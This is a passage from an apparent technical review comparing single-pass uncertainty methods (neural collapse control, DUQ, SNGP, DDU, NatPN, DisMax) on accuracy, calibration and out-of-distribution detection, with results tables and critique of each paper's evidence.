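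With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, about 61% of the original sum remains after 10,000 steps, but less than 1% remains after 100,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that collapse without weight decay is possible in simplified models if training goes on forever. The weights then grow without limit, so a fixed sum presumably becomes negligible relative to them.

Neural collapse also depends on how the training rule applies weight decay. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so the steps for different classes no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues found that Adam still often produced neural collapse when decay entered as a penalty in the loss, but AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights directly, did not. In one comparison on pictures of clothing, their measure of the spread within classes ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. The AdamW value was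 still 97% lower than at the start of training, so AdamW can produce strong clustering without the full geometric pattern.

Momentum also strengthened collapse under ordinary gradient descent. Two networks trained with the same weight decay but different momentum reached almost the same training loss, but their degree of collapse differed considerably. The decay coefficient alone is therefore a poor predictor of how tightly a network's features cluster.

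### Clustering, detection and transfer

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, directly examined how feature clustering relates to OOD detection. They kept AdamW's weight decay coefficient fixed at 0.05, so their results don't show the effect of varying it. Their first experiment compared the layers of one 17-layer VGG image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with tighter clusters were better for OOD detection, with a correlation of 0.77.

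The same layers were worse for transfer to new classes, with a correlation of −0.60. To measure transfer, Harun and colleagues froze the network, took its features for images of new classes, and trained a new classifier on those features with the correct labels. ID accuracy, by contrast, is measured on the original 100 classes. A network can distinguish its own classes very well and still discard details that would distinguish others. Harun and colleagues therefore report a conflict between OOD detection and transfer, not between any two of accuracy, calibration and OOD detection.

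Correlations across layers are also weak evidence that clustering affects detection. Later layers are more tightly clustered, but they differ from earlier ones in many other ways, any of which could affect detection.

Their remedy is to use different layers for the two purposes. They divide the network into an encoder, whose features are used for transfer, and a projector, which consists of two further layers between the encoder and the classifier. The network still needs only one forward pass.

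In the encoder, they discourage clustering with an extra term in the training loss. It scales each feature vector to length one, giving $u_n$, and finds its nearest neighbour among the $N$ examples in the batch:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \min_{i \neq n} \lVert u_n - u_i \rVert.$$

The term grows as neighbours move closer, so it keeps the features spread out. It estimates negative entropy, where entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. Harun and colleagues prove that entropy falls to minus infinity if every class collapses to a point, so the penalty would then become infinite. They give the term a weight of 0.05, so halving all the nearest-neighbour distances would add about 0.035 to the loss.

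In the projector they do the opposite. They set its weights in advance to the evenly spaced arrangement that is the second sign of neural collapse, and never train them. They also scale the projector's output to length one. The encoder must then learn features that classify well after passing through this fixed projector.

They experimented with five networks in all, and their main results cover three: a VGG, a ResNet and a small vision transformer. Transfer error and FPR95 are averages over eight OOD datasets, with energy as the OOD score, and a lower spread means tighter clusters:

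| Network | Features used | ID error | Spread within classes | Transfer error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 12.18% | 0.77 | 49.54% | 94.92% |
| | New design, encoder | 15.52% | 2.18 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| | New design, projector | 12.62% | 0.39 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 15.38% | 1.11 | 49.42% | 97.40% |
| | New design, encoder | 20.14% | 1.76 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
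| | New design, projector | 16.14% | 0.34 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| Small transformer | Ordinary network | 31.78% | 2.47 | 52.68% | 90.17% |
| | New design, encoder | 33.94% | 5.77 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
| | New design, projector | 32.04% | 2.75 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

Within each new network, the projector had lower ID error and better detection than the encoder, so accuracy and detection did not conflict there. Compared with ordinary networks, the new design greatly improved detection for the VGG and the ResNet, but ID error rose by 0.4 and 0.8 points respectively. For the transformer, detection improved by 7 points and ID error rose by 0.3 points.

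The ordinary VGG and ResNet were an unusually easy baseline to beat. They did no better than guessing, which gives an FPR95 of 95%. Label smoothing may be one reason. Harun and colleagues used it to train all their networks, and Wang and colleagues found that it squeezes the logits, and therefore the energy score, into a narrow range. A score based on distances between features might have given the ordinary networks a better result and reduced the new design's advantage.

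The table also shows that tighter clusters do not always give better detection. The transformer's projector had slightly looser clusters than the ordinary transformer but a lower FPR95. The VGG's encoder had much looser clusters than the ordinary VGG and also did better at detection.

Changes to the projector give further reason for doubt. Replacing the fixed projector with a trainable one in the VGG raised ID error from 12.62% to 15.10% and FPR95 from 65.10% to 74.00%. The trainable version also had looser clusters, as the rule predicts. But a fixed projector with one layer had slightly tighter clusters than the standard two-layer one (0.375 against 0.393) and a far worse FPR95, at 87.37%. A wider projector had even tighter clusters, at 0.320, and its FPR95 was also worse than the standard design's, at 69.73%. Both versions had less evenly spaced class means than the standard design, so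 the arrangement of the clusters may matter as much for detection as their tightness.

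## Comparisons of networks trained to preserve distances between inputs

Tight clusters help detection only if OOD inputs land outside them. One family of methods tries to ensure this by making distances between features reflect distances between inputs. An image unlike any training image should then have features far from theirs, and a distance or density score can flag it. The best-known methods of this kind are DUQ, SNGP and DDU. All three aim to satisfy

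$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, where $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes to an image from causing large changes in its features, which would hurt accuracy on new images. The upper bound is not enough by itself, because a network that gives every input the same features also satisfies it.

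The lower bound could reduce accuracy, as in the $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$ example. Experiments have to show how large that cost is in practice.

### DUQ: class centroids and a gradient penalty

DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced, replaces softmax with distances to class centres. Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, which is a running average of that class's training features after multiplication by a matrix $W_c$. The matrix lets each class ignore features it does not need. The score for class $c$ is a radial kernel, a function that depends only on distance:

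$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the value van Amersfoort and colleagues used for images, an average squared gap of 0.01 per entry gives a score of 0.61, and one of 0.05 gives 0.08. The network predicts the class with the highest score and uses that same score for OOD detection. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not add up to one, so DUQ can give every class a score near zero.

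Training pushes the score of the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0. To prevent feature collapse, it adds a gradient penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Bigr\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the sum of the scores changes at a rate of exactly one in the input direction where it changes fastest. It therefore discourages both too little and too much sensitivity to the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that it does not control the other directions, so collapse remains mathematically possible and the case for the penalty is based on experiments.

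They varied $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty, on two tasks. One used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the other a small network trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST):

| Training data → OOD data | Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers (SVHN) | Ordinary softmax | 94.1% | 90.6% |
| | DUQ, no penalty | 94.2% | 86.1% |
| | DUQ, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 93.2% | 92.7% |
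| Clothing → handwritten digits | Ordinary softmax | 92.4% | 84.3% |
| | DUQ, no penalty | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| | DUQ, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 92.4% | 95.5% |
| | DUQ, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| | DUQ, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.9% | 93.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adding DUQ's penalty raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers by 6.6 points and lowered accuracy by one point. Only the penalty changed, so this is good evidence of a trade-off within DUQ. But DUQ without the penalty was worse than an ordinary network at detecting house numbers, and DUQ with the penalty was only 2.1 points better than the ordinary network.

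There was no such trade-off on the clothing images. The new output layer alone raised AUROC by more than ten points without any loss of accuracy, and adding a strong penalty made both slightly worse. The best penalty for detection therefore depends on the data, and users cannot choose it by accuracy. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ whose scores best separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images, a method that requires no OOD data. They did not report ECE, and left a calibrated version of DUQ to future work.

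### SNGP: spectral normalization and a Gaussian-process layer

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argue that DUQ's penalty suits residual networks badly. A residual block adds a correction to its own input, so its output is $x + g(x)$. The easiest way to make such a block change at a rate of one is to set $g$ to zero, in which case the block does nothing. Their method, SNGP, limits how fast $g$ can change instead. Suppose $g$ never changes more than $\alpha$ times as much as its input, with $\alpha < 1$. Then

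$$\lVert x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

so the block can shrink the distance between two inputs but never reduce it to zero.

The guarantee weakens with depth. After $m$ blocks, a distance is between $(1-\alpha)^m$ and $(1+\alpha)^m$ times its original size. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, that range is about 0.001 to 58, so two very different images could still end up with almost the same features.

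SNGP enforces the limit through spectral normalization. At every training step, it estimates the spectral norm $s$ of each weight matrix $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If $s$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, SNGP replaces $W$ with $cW/s$. The proof requires $c < 1$, but users often choose a much higher value. *probly* (2026) uses 6 in its version of SNGP for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Liu, Lin and colleagues treat $c$ as adjustable because dropout and batch normalization also rescale the blocks. But with $c = 6$, the argument above no longer guarantees any minimum distance.

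The second part of SNGP is the output layer, an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process assumes that inputs with similar features have similar logits, and becomes more uncertain the less an input resembles the training examples. SNGP measures the similarity of two feature vectors as $\exp(-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2)$, which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 but only 0.0003 at a distance of 4. Comparing each input with every training example would take too long, so SNGP uses an approximation:

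1. It converts the features into $D = 1{,}024$ new ones, $\Phi = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Ah+b)$, where $A$ and $b$ are random and fixed.
2. It computes the logits $m_k = \Phi^\top\beta_k$. Training fits the weights $\beta_k$ as in an ordinary last layer.
3. During the last pass through the training data, it estimates how precisely the data determine these weights. The result is a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which gives each input a variance $v = \Phi^\top\Sigma\Phi$.
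4. It uses the variance to reduce the confidence.

For the last step, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, use

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

This gives each input its own temperature. For example, a variance of 7.6 has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 2$. Spectral normalization is meant to help OOD detection by preserving distances. The output layer is meant to help both detection and calibration by turning those distances into suitable confidence.

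Users can also multiply all the variances by one number, fitted on held-out ID data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues found that this number affects calibration but generally has little effect on OOD detection, probably because it doesn't change how the inputs rank by uncertainty. Users could then calibrate SNGP without making its detection worse.

The original experiments instead drew ten random sets of logits for each input and averaged the resulting probabilities. The main network still ran only once, so this is a borderline case of a single deterministic network. In the 2022 work, the formula and the sampling performed similarly.

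### What each part of SNGP contributes

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested SNGP and each of its two parts on CIFAR-100 with WRN-28-10, averaging ten runs. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall. The AUPR of random guessing depends on the mix of ID and OOD images, so the values are comparable only within a column:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-10 |
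|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 8.5% | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| DUQ | 78.5% | 11.9% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Spectral normalization only | 79.9% | 9.8% | 87.9% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 79.2% | 6.4% | 87.6% | 74.6% |
| SNGP | 79.9% | 2.5% | 92.3% | 80.1% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 80.2% | 2.1% | 88.8% | 78.0% |

DUQ was worse than the ordinary network on every measure. SNGP was as accurate as the ordinary network and much better at both calibration and detection. Macêdo and colleagues reuse these figures when they evaluate DisMax.

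The rows that test each part separately are more informative than the comparison with DUQ, because they change one thing at a time. The Gaussian-process layer alone improved calibration but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, which looks like a trade-off. Adding spectral normalization recovered the accuracy and improved calibration further. Detection clearly improved only when the two parts were combined. This fits the theory, because an output layer that measures distances helps little if the features have lost them, and an ordinary output layer ignores distances even if the features preserve them.

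On CIFAR-10, SNGP had almost the same accuracy as the ordinary network (95.9% and 96.0%), but it reduced ECE from 2.3% to 1.8% and raised AUPR with CIFAR-100 as OOD data from 83.5% to 90.5%. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.6% and reduced ECE from 15.3% to 9.0%. When BERT, a language network, was trained to recognise requests to a chatbot, SNGP raised AUROC for detecting requests outside the chatbot's range from 89.7% to 96.9%. SNGP took about 7 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-100, compared with 5 for the ordinary network and 42 for the ensemble.

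Liu, Lin and colleagues chose an OOD score that they had found to work better for distance-aware networks, which may have favoured SNGP somewhat.

### DDU: separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a network with well-behaved features needs a special output layer at all. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax network with residual connections and spectral normalization. It then adds a detector in three steps:

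1. Run all the training images through the finished network once and record their features.
2. For each class $c$, compute its share of the data $\pi_c$, its mean $\mu_c$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$.
3. Score a new input by the density of the training features around it:

$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. A low $q(h)$ means the input is unfamiliar. This score closely resembles the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, but it uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. Mukhoti and colleagues found that using separate matrices detects OOD inputs better than using one shared matrix.

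If the density is high enough, the user can rely on the softmax probabilities. Their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, then measures ambiguity. It is 0.69 when two classes each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. Spectral normalization is meant to help detection, the softmax layer provides accuracy and calibration, and the density serves only as a warning. Temperature scaling can correct the probabilities without affecting the density.

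Entropy is thus meant for cases like Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's blurry cow, and density for cases like their screwdriver. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this division on DirtyMNIST, which contains clear and ambiguous digits, with pictures of clothing as OOD data. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization, only entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, and only density separated digits from clothing. In two networks without residual connections, even the densities of digits and clothing overlapped. DUQ's single score has a similar problem, because an ambiguous digit lies between two centroids and looks far from both.

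Softmax entropy is an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the average entropy of its members plus a measure of their disagreement. Suppose this total is 0.6 for both an unfamiliar input and a familiar one, but the disagreement is 0.4 for the unfamiliar input and 0.1 for the familiar one. The members' average entropy is then 0.2 for the unfamiliar input and 0.5 for the familiar one. At least one member must therefore be more certain about the unfamiliar input than about the familiar one, and a network trained alone could behave like that member.

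Nor could the Gaussian density take over the job of the softmax layer. For a model of features and classes together,

$$\log q(y,h) = \log q(y\mid h) + \log q(h).$$

The first term rewards good class probabilities and the second rewards a good description of the features. Mukhoti and colleagues show that a model with one Gaussian per class generally cannot be optimal for both terms. In an artificial example with 4% of labels wrong, Gaussians fitted as in DDU indicated no ambiguity at a point where the labels were uncertain. Calibration and detection therefore conflict, but only when a single restricted model is used for both. DDU avoids the conflict by using two models on the same features.

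### How the three methods compare

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on WRN-28-10 over 25 runs. All the ECE values are after temperature scaling. For the ensemble of five networks, the OOD score is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary softmax | 95.98% | 0.85% | 94.44% | 88.42% |
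| | DUQ | 94.60% | 1.55% | 93.71% | 86.83% |
| | SNGP | 96.04% | 1.80% | 94.00% | 89.97% |
| | DDU | 95.97% | 0.85% | 97.86% | 91.07% |
| | Ensemble | 96.59% | 0.76% | 97.73% | 90.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary softmax | 80.26% | 4.62% | 77.42% | 81.53% |
| | SNGP | 80.00% | 4.33% | 85.71% | 78.85% |
| | DDU | 80.98% | 4.10% | 87.53% | 83.13% |
| | Ensemble | 82.79% | 3.32% | 79.54% | 82.95% |

DDU detected OOD images better than the ordinary network in every case. Its accuracy and ECE were practically the same as the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100. The ensemble was still more accurate and better calibrated than DDU.

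Most of SNGP's advantage in calibration disappeared. In the original experiments, its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6 points lower than the ordinary network's. Here the difference was 0.3 points, and SNGP was worse on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling probably explains much of this, since it helps an overconfident ordinary network most. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, rates SNGP as equal to an ensemble on calibration and OOD detection. The table only partly supports this, because SNGP's ECE was more than twice the ensemble's on CIFAR-10 and one point higher on CIFAR-100.

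DUQ is missing from the CIFAR-100 rows because it failed to train on that dataset, although Liu, Lin and colleagues had trained it to 78.5% accuracy. Liu, Padhy and colleagues also found that DUQ's penalty can make training unstable and restrict the network too much on harder tasks. DUQ's poor results may therefore come from this penalty, not from the general aim of preserving distances.

The table does not show how much of DDU's gain comes from spectral normalization and how much from the density score, because the ordinary network used softmax entropy instead. Results on ImageNet suggest that the architecture matters. The OOD data were ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers:

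| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, energy | AUROC, DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 50.7% | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 76.8% | 50.4% | 54.9% | 63.2% |
| VGG-16 | 72.5% | 50.5% | 51.2% | 51.7% |

The density score was hardly better than guessing on VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Even the best result, 63.2%, is too low to be much use in practice.

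DDU also needs enough data to fit its Gaussians. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, compared it with their own method on an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes. With 2,000 training points the two methods gave similar results, but with 200, DDU's scores became rough and missed the uncertain region between the classes. Real datasets can also be too small. WRN-28-10 passes 640 features to its last layer, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix without some correction.

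Haas and colleagues later reported that normalizing DDU's feature vectors improved both accuracy and out-of-distribution detection, another case in which the two did not conflict.

### Performance on shifted data

Most of these tests use either ordinary test images or images of unfamiliar classes. Data can also shift while the classes stay the same, for example when it gets dark. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) examined such shifts in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* and concluded that the methods detect OOD data well but are poorly calibrated under realistic shifts.

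The paper measures calibration with rAULC, which sorts predictions from most to least certain and checks whether the correct ones come first. It is 0 for a random order and 100 for a perfect one. Like AUROC, it depends only on order, so a network could have a perfect rAULC and still be far too confident. The finding is therefore about how well uncertainty separates right from wrong answers. It does not show that the methods have a poor ECE, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

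On CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of noise, the best of the methods did well. The table gives averages over five ResNet-18s:

| Method | Accuracy without noise | rAULC with noise | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 84.5% | 43.4 | 83.1% |
| DUQ | 77.2% | 37.2 | 76.8% |
| SNGP | 85.5% | 64.6 | 85.3% |
| DDU | 85.5% | 34.3 | 69.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.0% | 65.5 | 85.2% |

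SNGP did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout, which needs many forward passes. DDU's AUROC was 69.0%, far below the 97.86% that Mukhoti and colleagues reported on the same pair of datasets. The networks in this comparison were much less accurate than theirs (about 85% against 96%), so differences in architecture and training probably explain much of the gap. DDU computes its density directly from the features, so poor features may harm it more than the other methods.

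For a realistic test, Postels and colleagues used a driving simulator. They trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes at midday, then lowered the sun until it was just below the horizon. rAULC was 25.9 for ordinary softmax, 66.7 for SNGP and 91.2 for Monte Carlo dropout. A third single-pass method, MIR, which trains the features so that the input can be reconstructed from them, reached 72.5. Accuracy at midday was similar for all four, so SNGP and MIR greatly improved rAULC over the ordinary network without losing accuracy. Neither matched Monte Carlo dropout, which uses many passes.

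Postels and colleagues posed a more serious challenge to the theory when they varied the strength of the distance constraints and found no sign that stronger ones led to better OOD detection. They suspect that the usual distance between images, which compares them pixel by pixel, has little to do with meaning. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change the pixels more than replacing it with a similar-looking dog. Liu, Lin and colleagues had argued that the two bounds together usually make a network preserve meaningful differences, because the upper bound makes it less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels. But if that were the main reason for SNGP's success, the strength of the constraints should matter.

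### Does preventing feature collapse help?

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, acknowledge these limitations but argue that better design choices can improve single-pass methods. They tested two. DUE resembles SNGP but approximates the Gaussian process in a different way, with a small set of learned reference points. NatPN fits a density to the features and uses it to correct the class probabilities:

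$$p = \frac{n_0 u + n(x)\chi(x)}{n_0 + n(x)}.$$

Here $\chi(x)$ is an ordinary softmax prediction, $u$ gives every class the same probability, $n(x)$ grows with the density around the input, and $n_0$ is fixed. With ten classes, $n_0 = 10$ and a softmax confidence of 95%, the final confidence is 86.5% for a familiar input with $n(x) = 90$, but 10% for an unfamiliar one with $n(x) = 0$.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the constraints against feature collapse by comparing networks without residual connections, networks with them, and networks with both residual connections and spectral normalization. The constraints reduced collapse in artificial examples, mostly because of the residual connections. They improved out-of-distribution detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on images of tissue from different hospitals. They also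 lowered performance on shifted data.

The shifted digits are coloured by removing one of the three colour channels. A network that has to preserve distances must represent this change, even though colour is irrelevant to which digit is shown. This can help the network detect that a coloured digit is unusual, but makes it harder to classify the digit correctly. The trade-off is between detection and accuracy on shifted data, so it need not appear in accuracy on ordinary test images, which is what most papers report.

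Charpentier and colleagues also advise "decoupling" the feature extractor from the part that estimates uncertainty. By this they mean separate learning rates, which improved the Brier score and detection for both methods. They do not recommend separate stages of training. With NatPN on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18, the averages over five runs were:

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC of the density |
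|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 71.1% | 41.1 | 63.9% |
| Features frozen | 72.0% | 42.2 | 53.5% |
| Both together, last layer reset | 71.6% | 40.8 | 69.0% |
| Features frozen, last layer reset | 71.8% | 41.0 | 61.9% |

Freezing the features gave slightly higher accuracy than joint training but much worse detection. Joint training probably helps because it can adapt the features to suit the density. Resetting the last layer before the final training nearly removed the difference in accuracy, but joint training was still better at detection, so this trade-off also depends on the details of training. For DUE, training jointly or separately made little difference.

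The quality of the network mattered far more. Charpentier and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and continued their training on CIFAR-100. Detection is an average over five OOD datasets, measured by density for NatPN and by entropy for DUE:

| Network | NatPN accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | DUE accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.3% | 33.7 | 81.8% | 78.9% | 36.6 | 88.0% |
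| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 23.7 | 89.1% | 82.4% | 28.1 | 90.2% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 88.4% | 17.1 | 89.5% | 86.9% | 21.1 | 89.4% |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 88.0% | 18.5 | 90.2% | 86.9% | 23.2 | 89.9% |

Every larger network beat the ResNet-18 on all three measures. The Brier score partly reflects accuracy, so a better score does not prove that calibration improved. But these results give no evidence that a more accurate network has to be worse at out-of-distribution detection.

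The pretraining contributed to these results. For NatPN with a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights instead of training from scratch raised accuracy from 78.5% to 84.2% and average AUROC from 85.8% to 89.1%. The network may have already seen some of the photographs in one OOD dataset, STL-10, because they come from ImageNet. That overlap cannot explain the gain on house numbers, where AUROC rose from 77.9% to 92.0%. With celebrity portraits as OOD data, however, AUROC fell from 76.2% to 64.8%. Better features can therefore improve both accuracy and average OOD detection while making some kinds of unfamiliar input harder to detect.

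## Methods reported to improve all three at once

A few papers report gains in accuracy, calibration and OOD detection from a change in training alone, with the same main network and one forward pass. Macêdo and colleagues' DisMax, which replaces the last layer and the training loss, has the broadest evidence among these methods. They also test its parts separately, so readers can see where the gains come from.

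### IsoMax+: distances to class prototypes

DisMax builds on an earlier last layer, IsoMax+. Macêdo (2022), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, describes how it works. Each class $k$ has a prototype $p_k$, a learned vector of the same size as the feature vector $h$. IsoMax+ scales both vectors to length one and measures the distance between them:

$$D_k = |d|\,\left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} - \frac{p_k}{\lVert p_k\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

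All classes share the learned number $d$. The logit of class $k$ is $-D_k$, so the network predicts the class with the nearest prototype. The OOD score is the negative distance to that prototype, so that ID inputs score higher.

Two vectors of length one at an angle $\theta$ are $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$ apart, so ranking inputs by smallest distance, as IsoMax+ does, is the same as ranking them by largest cosine, as Scaled Cosine does. During training, Scaled Cosine predicts a separate scale for each input, while IsoMax+ always multiplies the logits by 10.

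IsoMax+ drops this factor after training. Suppose $d = 1$, the nearest prototype is at a distance of 0.4 and nine others are at 1.4. Confidence is 99.96% with the factor and 23% without it. Macêdo justifies the low confidence with the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the most uncertain probabilities that fit what is known. But 23% is a poor estimate for a network that is usually right, so users have to fit a temperature afterwards. A temperature of 0.1 would restore the factor of 10.

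### A term that cancels

DisMax adds the mean distance to all $K$ prototypes to every logit:

$$z_k = -(D_k + \bar D), \qquad \bar D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j D_j.$$

This has no effect on the probabilities. With any scale $s$,

$$\frac{e^{-s(D_k+\bar D)}}{\sum_j e^{-s(D_j+\bar D)}} = \frac{e^{-s\bar D}\,e^{-sD_k}}{e^{-s\bar D}\sum_j e^{-sD_j}} = \frac{e^{-sD_k}}{\sum_j e^{-sD_j}}.$$

The loss and its gradients are also the same as for IsoMax+, so with exact arithmetic and the same random starts, the two methods would produce identical networks.

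Macêdo and colleagues acknowledge the cancellation but argue that the term still affects training, because computers round numbers. Their evidence is that, with all randomness fixed, IsoMax+ and DisMax each give the same result every time, but the two results differ. This is plausible, since thousands of training steps can amplify a tiny rounding difference. But such a difference should act like a new random start, so it doesn't explain why DisMax's results are better.

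The networks were also better at detecting house numbers (SVHN). With CIFAR-100 as training data and the minimum-distance score for both methods, the share of house numbers rejected when 95% of in-distribution images were accepted rose from 61.8% to 76.0% for WRN-28-10. It rose by 17.7 points for a DenseNet and by 9.5 points for a 34-layer ResNet. Each gain is larger than the two standard deviations combined, so rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

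A simpler explanation is that the detection score changed. Macêdo's code for IsoMax+ uses the largest logit as the minimum-distance score. If the DisMax experiments did the same, their score was $-(D_{\min}+\bar D)$, which includes the mean distance. The mean distance would then improve detection without having changed the network. Computing the score with and without the mean distance on one trained network would show whether this explanation is correct.

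### The composite score and the mixed images

For most OOD data, DisMax uses a score with three parts: the largest logit, the mean logit, and the entropy $H$ of the probabilities, which it subtracts. The largest logit is $-D_{\min}-\bar D$ and the mean logit is $-2\bar D$, so the score is

$$S = -D_{\min} - 3\bar D - H.$$

The mean distance counts three times as much as the distance to the nearest prototype. Macêdo and colleagues found that ID images are usually closer than OOD images even to the prototypes of classes they do not belong to. They suggest this is because training pulls ID images towards the prototypes.

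The cancellation weakens that argument. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly reward a small mean distance. With ten evenly spaced prototypes, as in neural collapse, and $d = 1$, an image exactly at its own prototype is 1.49 away from each of the others, while an input equally far from all ten is 1.41 away from each. The mean distance is still slightly smaller for the first image, at 1.34, because it includes one distance of zero. The mean can therefore be useful for detection, but the pattern that Macêdo and colleagues observed depends on how a particular network arranges its prototypes.

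DisMax's other new component is mixed training images, which are meant to train the network on intermediate probabilities as well as certainties. Half of each batch is ordinary images. Each image in the other half combines patches from four random training images, and each patch contributes a quarter of the target probability. If two patches come from cats, one from a dog and one from a ship, the target is 50% cat, 25% dog and 25% ship. An extra term in the loss penalises the difference between this target and the network's probabilities.

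### The headline results

Macêdo and colleagues trained each network five times. After training, they fitted a temperature for both the ordinary networks and DisMax. These are the results on CIFAR-100, with mixed images:

| Network, ordinary → DisMax | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR, CIFAR-10 | AUPR, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 77.3% → 79.4% | 1.55% → 1.54% | 71.3% → 74.4% | 87.5% → 96.4% |
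| ResNet-34 | 77.7% → 80.6% | 2.68% → 1.16% | 73.3% → 74.2% | 86.3% → 94.8% |
| WRN-28-10 | 79.9% → 83.0% | 2.72% → 1.43% | 75.4% → 76.0% | 86.0% → 97.0% |

No measure got worse. Calibration clearly improved for two of the three networks. The gain on near OOD data (CIFAR-10) was small for WRN-28-10 and counts as a tie under the paper's rule, which treats any difference smaller than the two error margins combined as a tie.

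With CIFAR-10 as training data, DisMax improved the accuracy and OOD detection of WRN-28-10 but not its calibration. Accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.0%, and AUPR with CIFAR-100 as OOD data rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. The ECE was 0.38% for the ordinary network and 0.43% for DisMax, another tie, so the result is still good evidence against a strict conflict.

### Where the trade-off returns

Experiments on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, make it possible to separate the new last layer from the mixed images. The near OOD data are from ImageNet-O, and the network is a ResNet-34:

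| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, ImageNet-O | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 65.6% | 2.12% | 69.5% | 73.8% |
| IsoMax+ | 63.7% | 1.49% | 73.9% | 98.0% |
| DisMax without mixed images | 64.2% | 1.56% | 79.0% | 99.7% |
| DisMax with mixed images | 68.0% | 2.60% | 72.8% | 92.9% |

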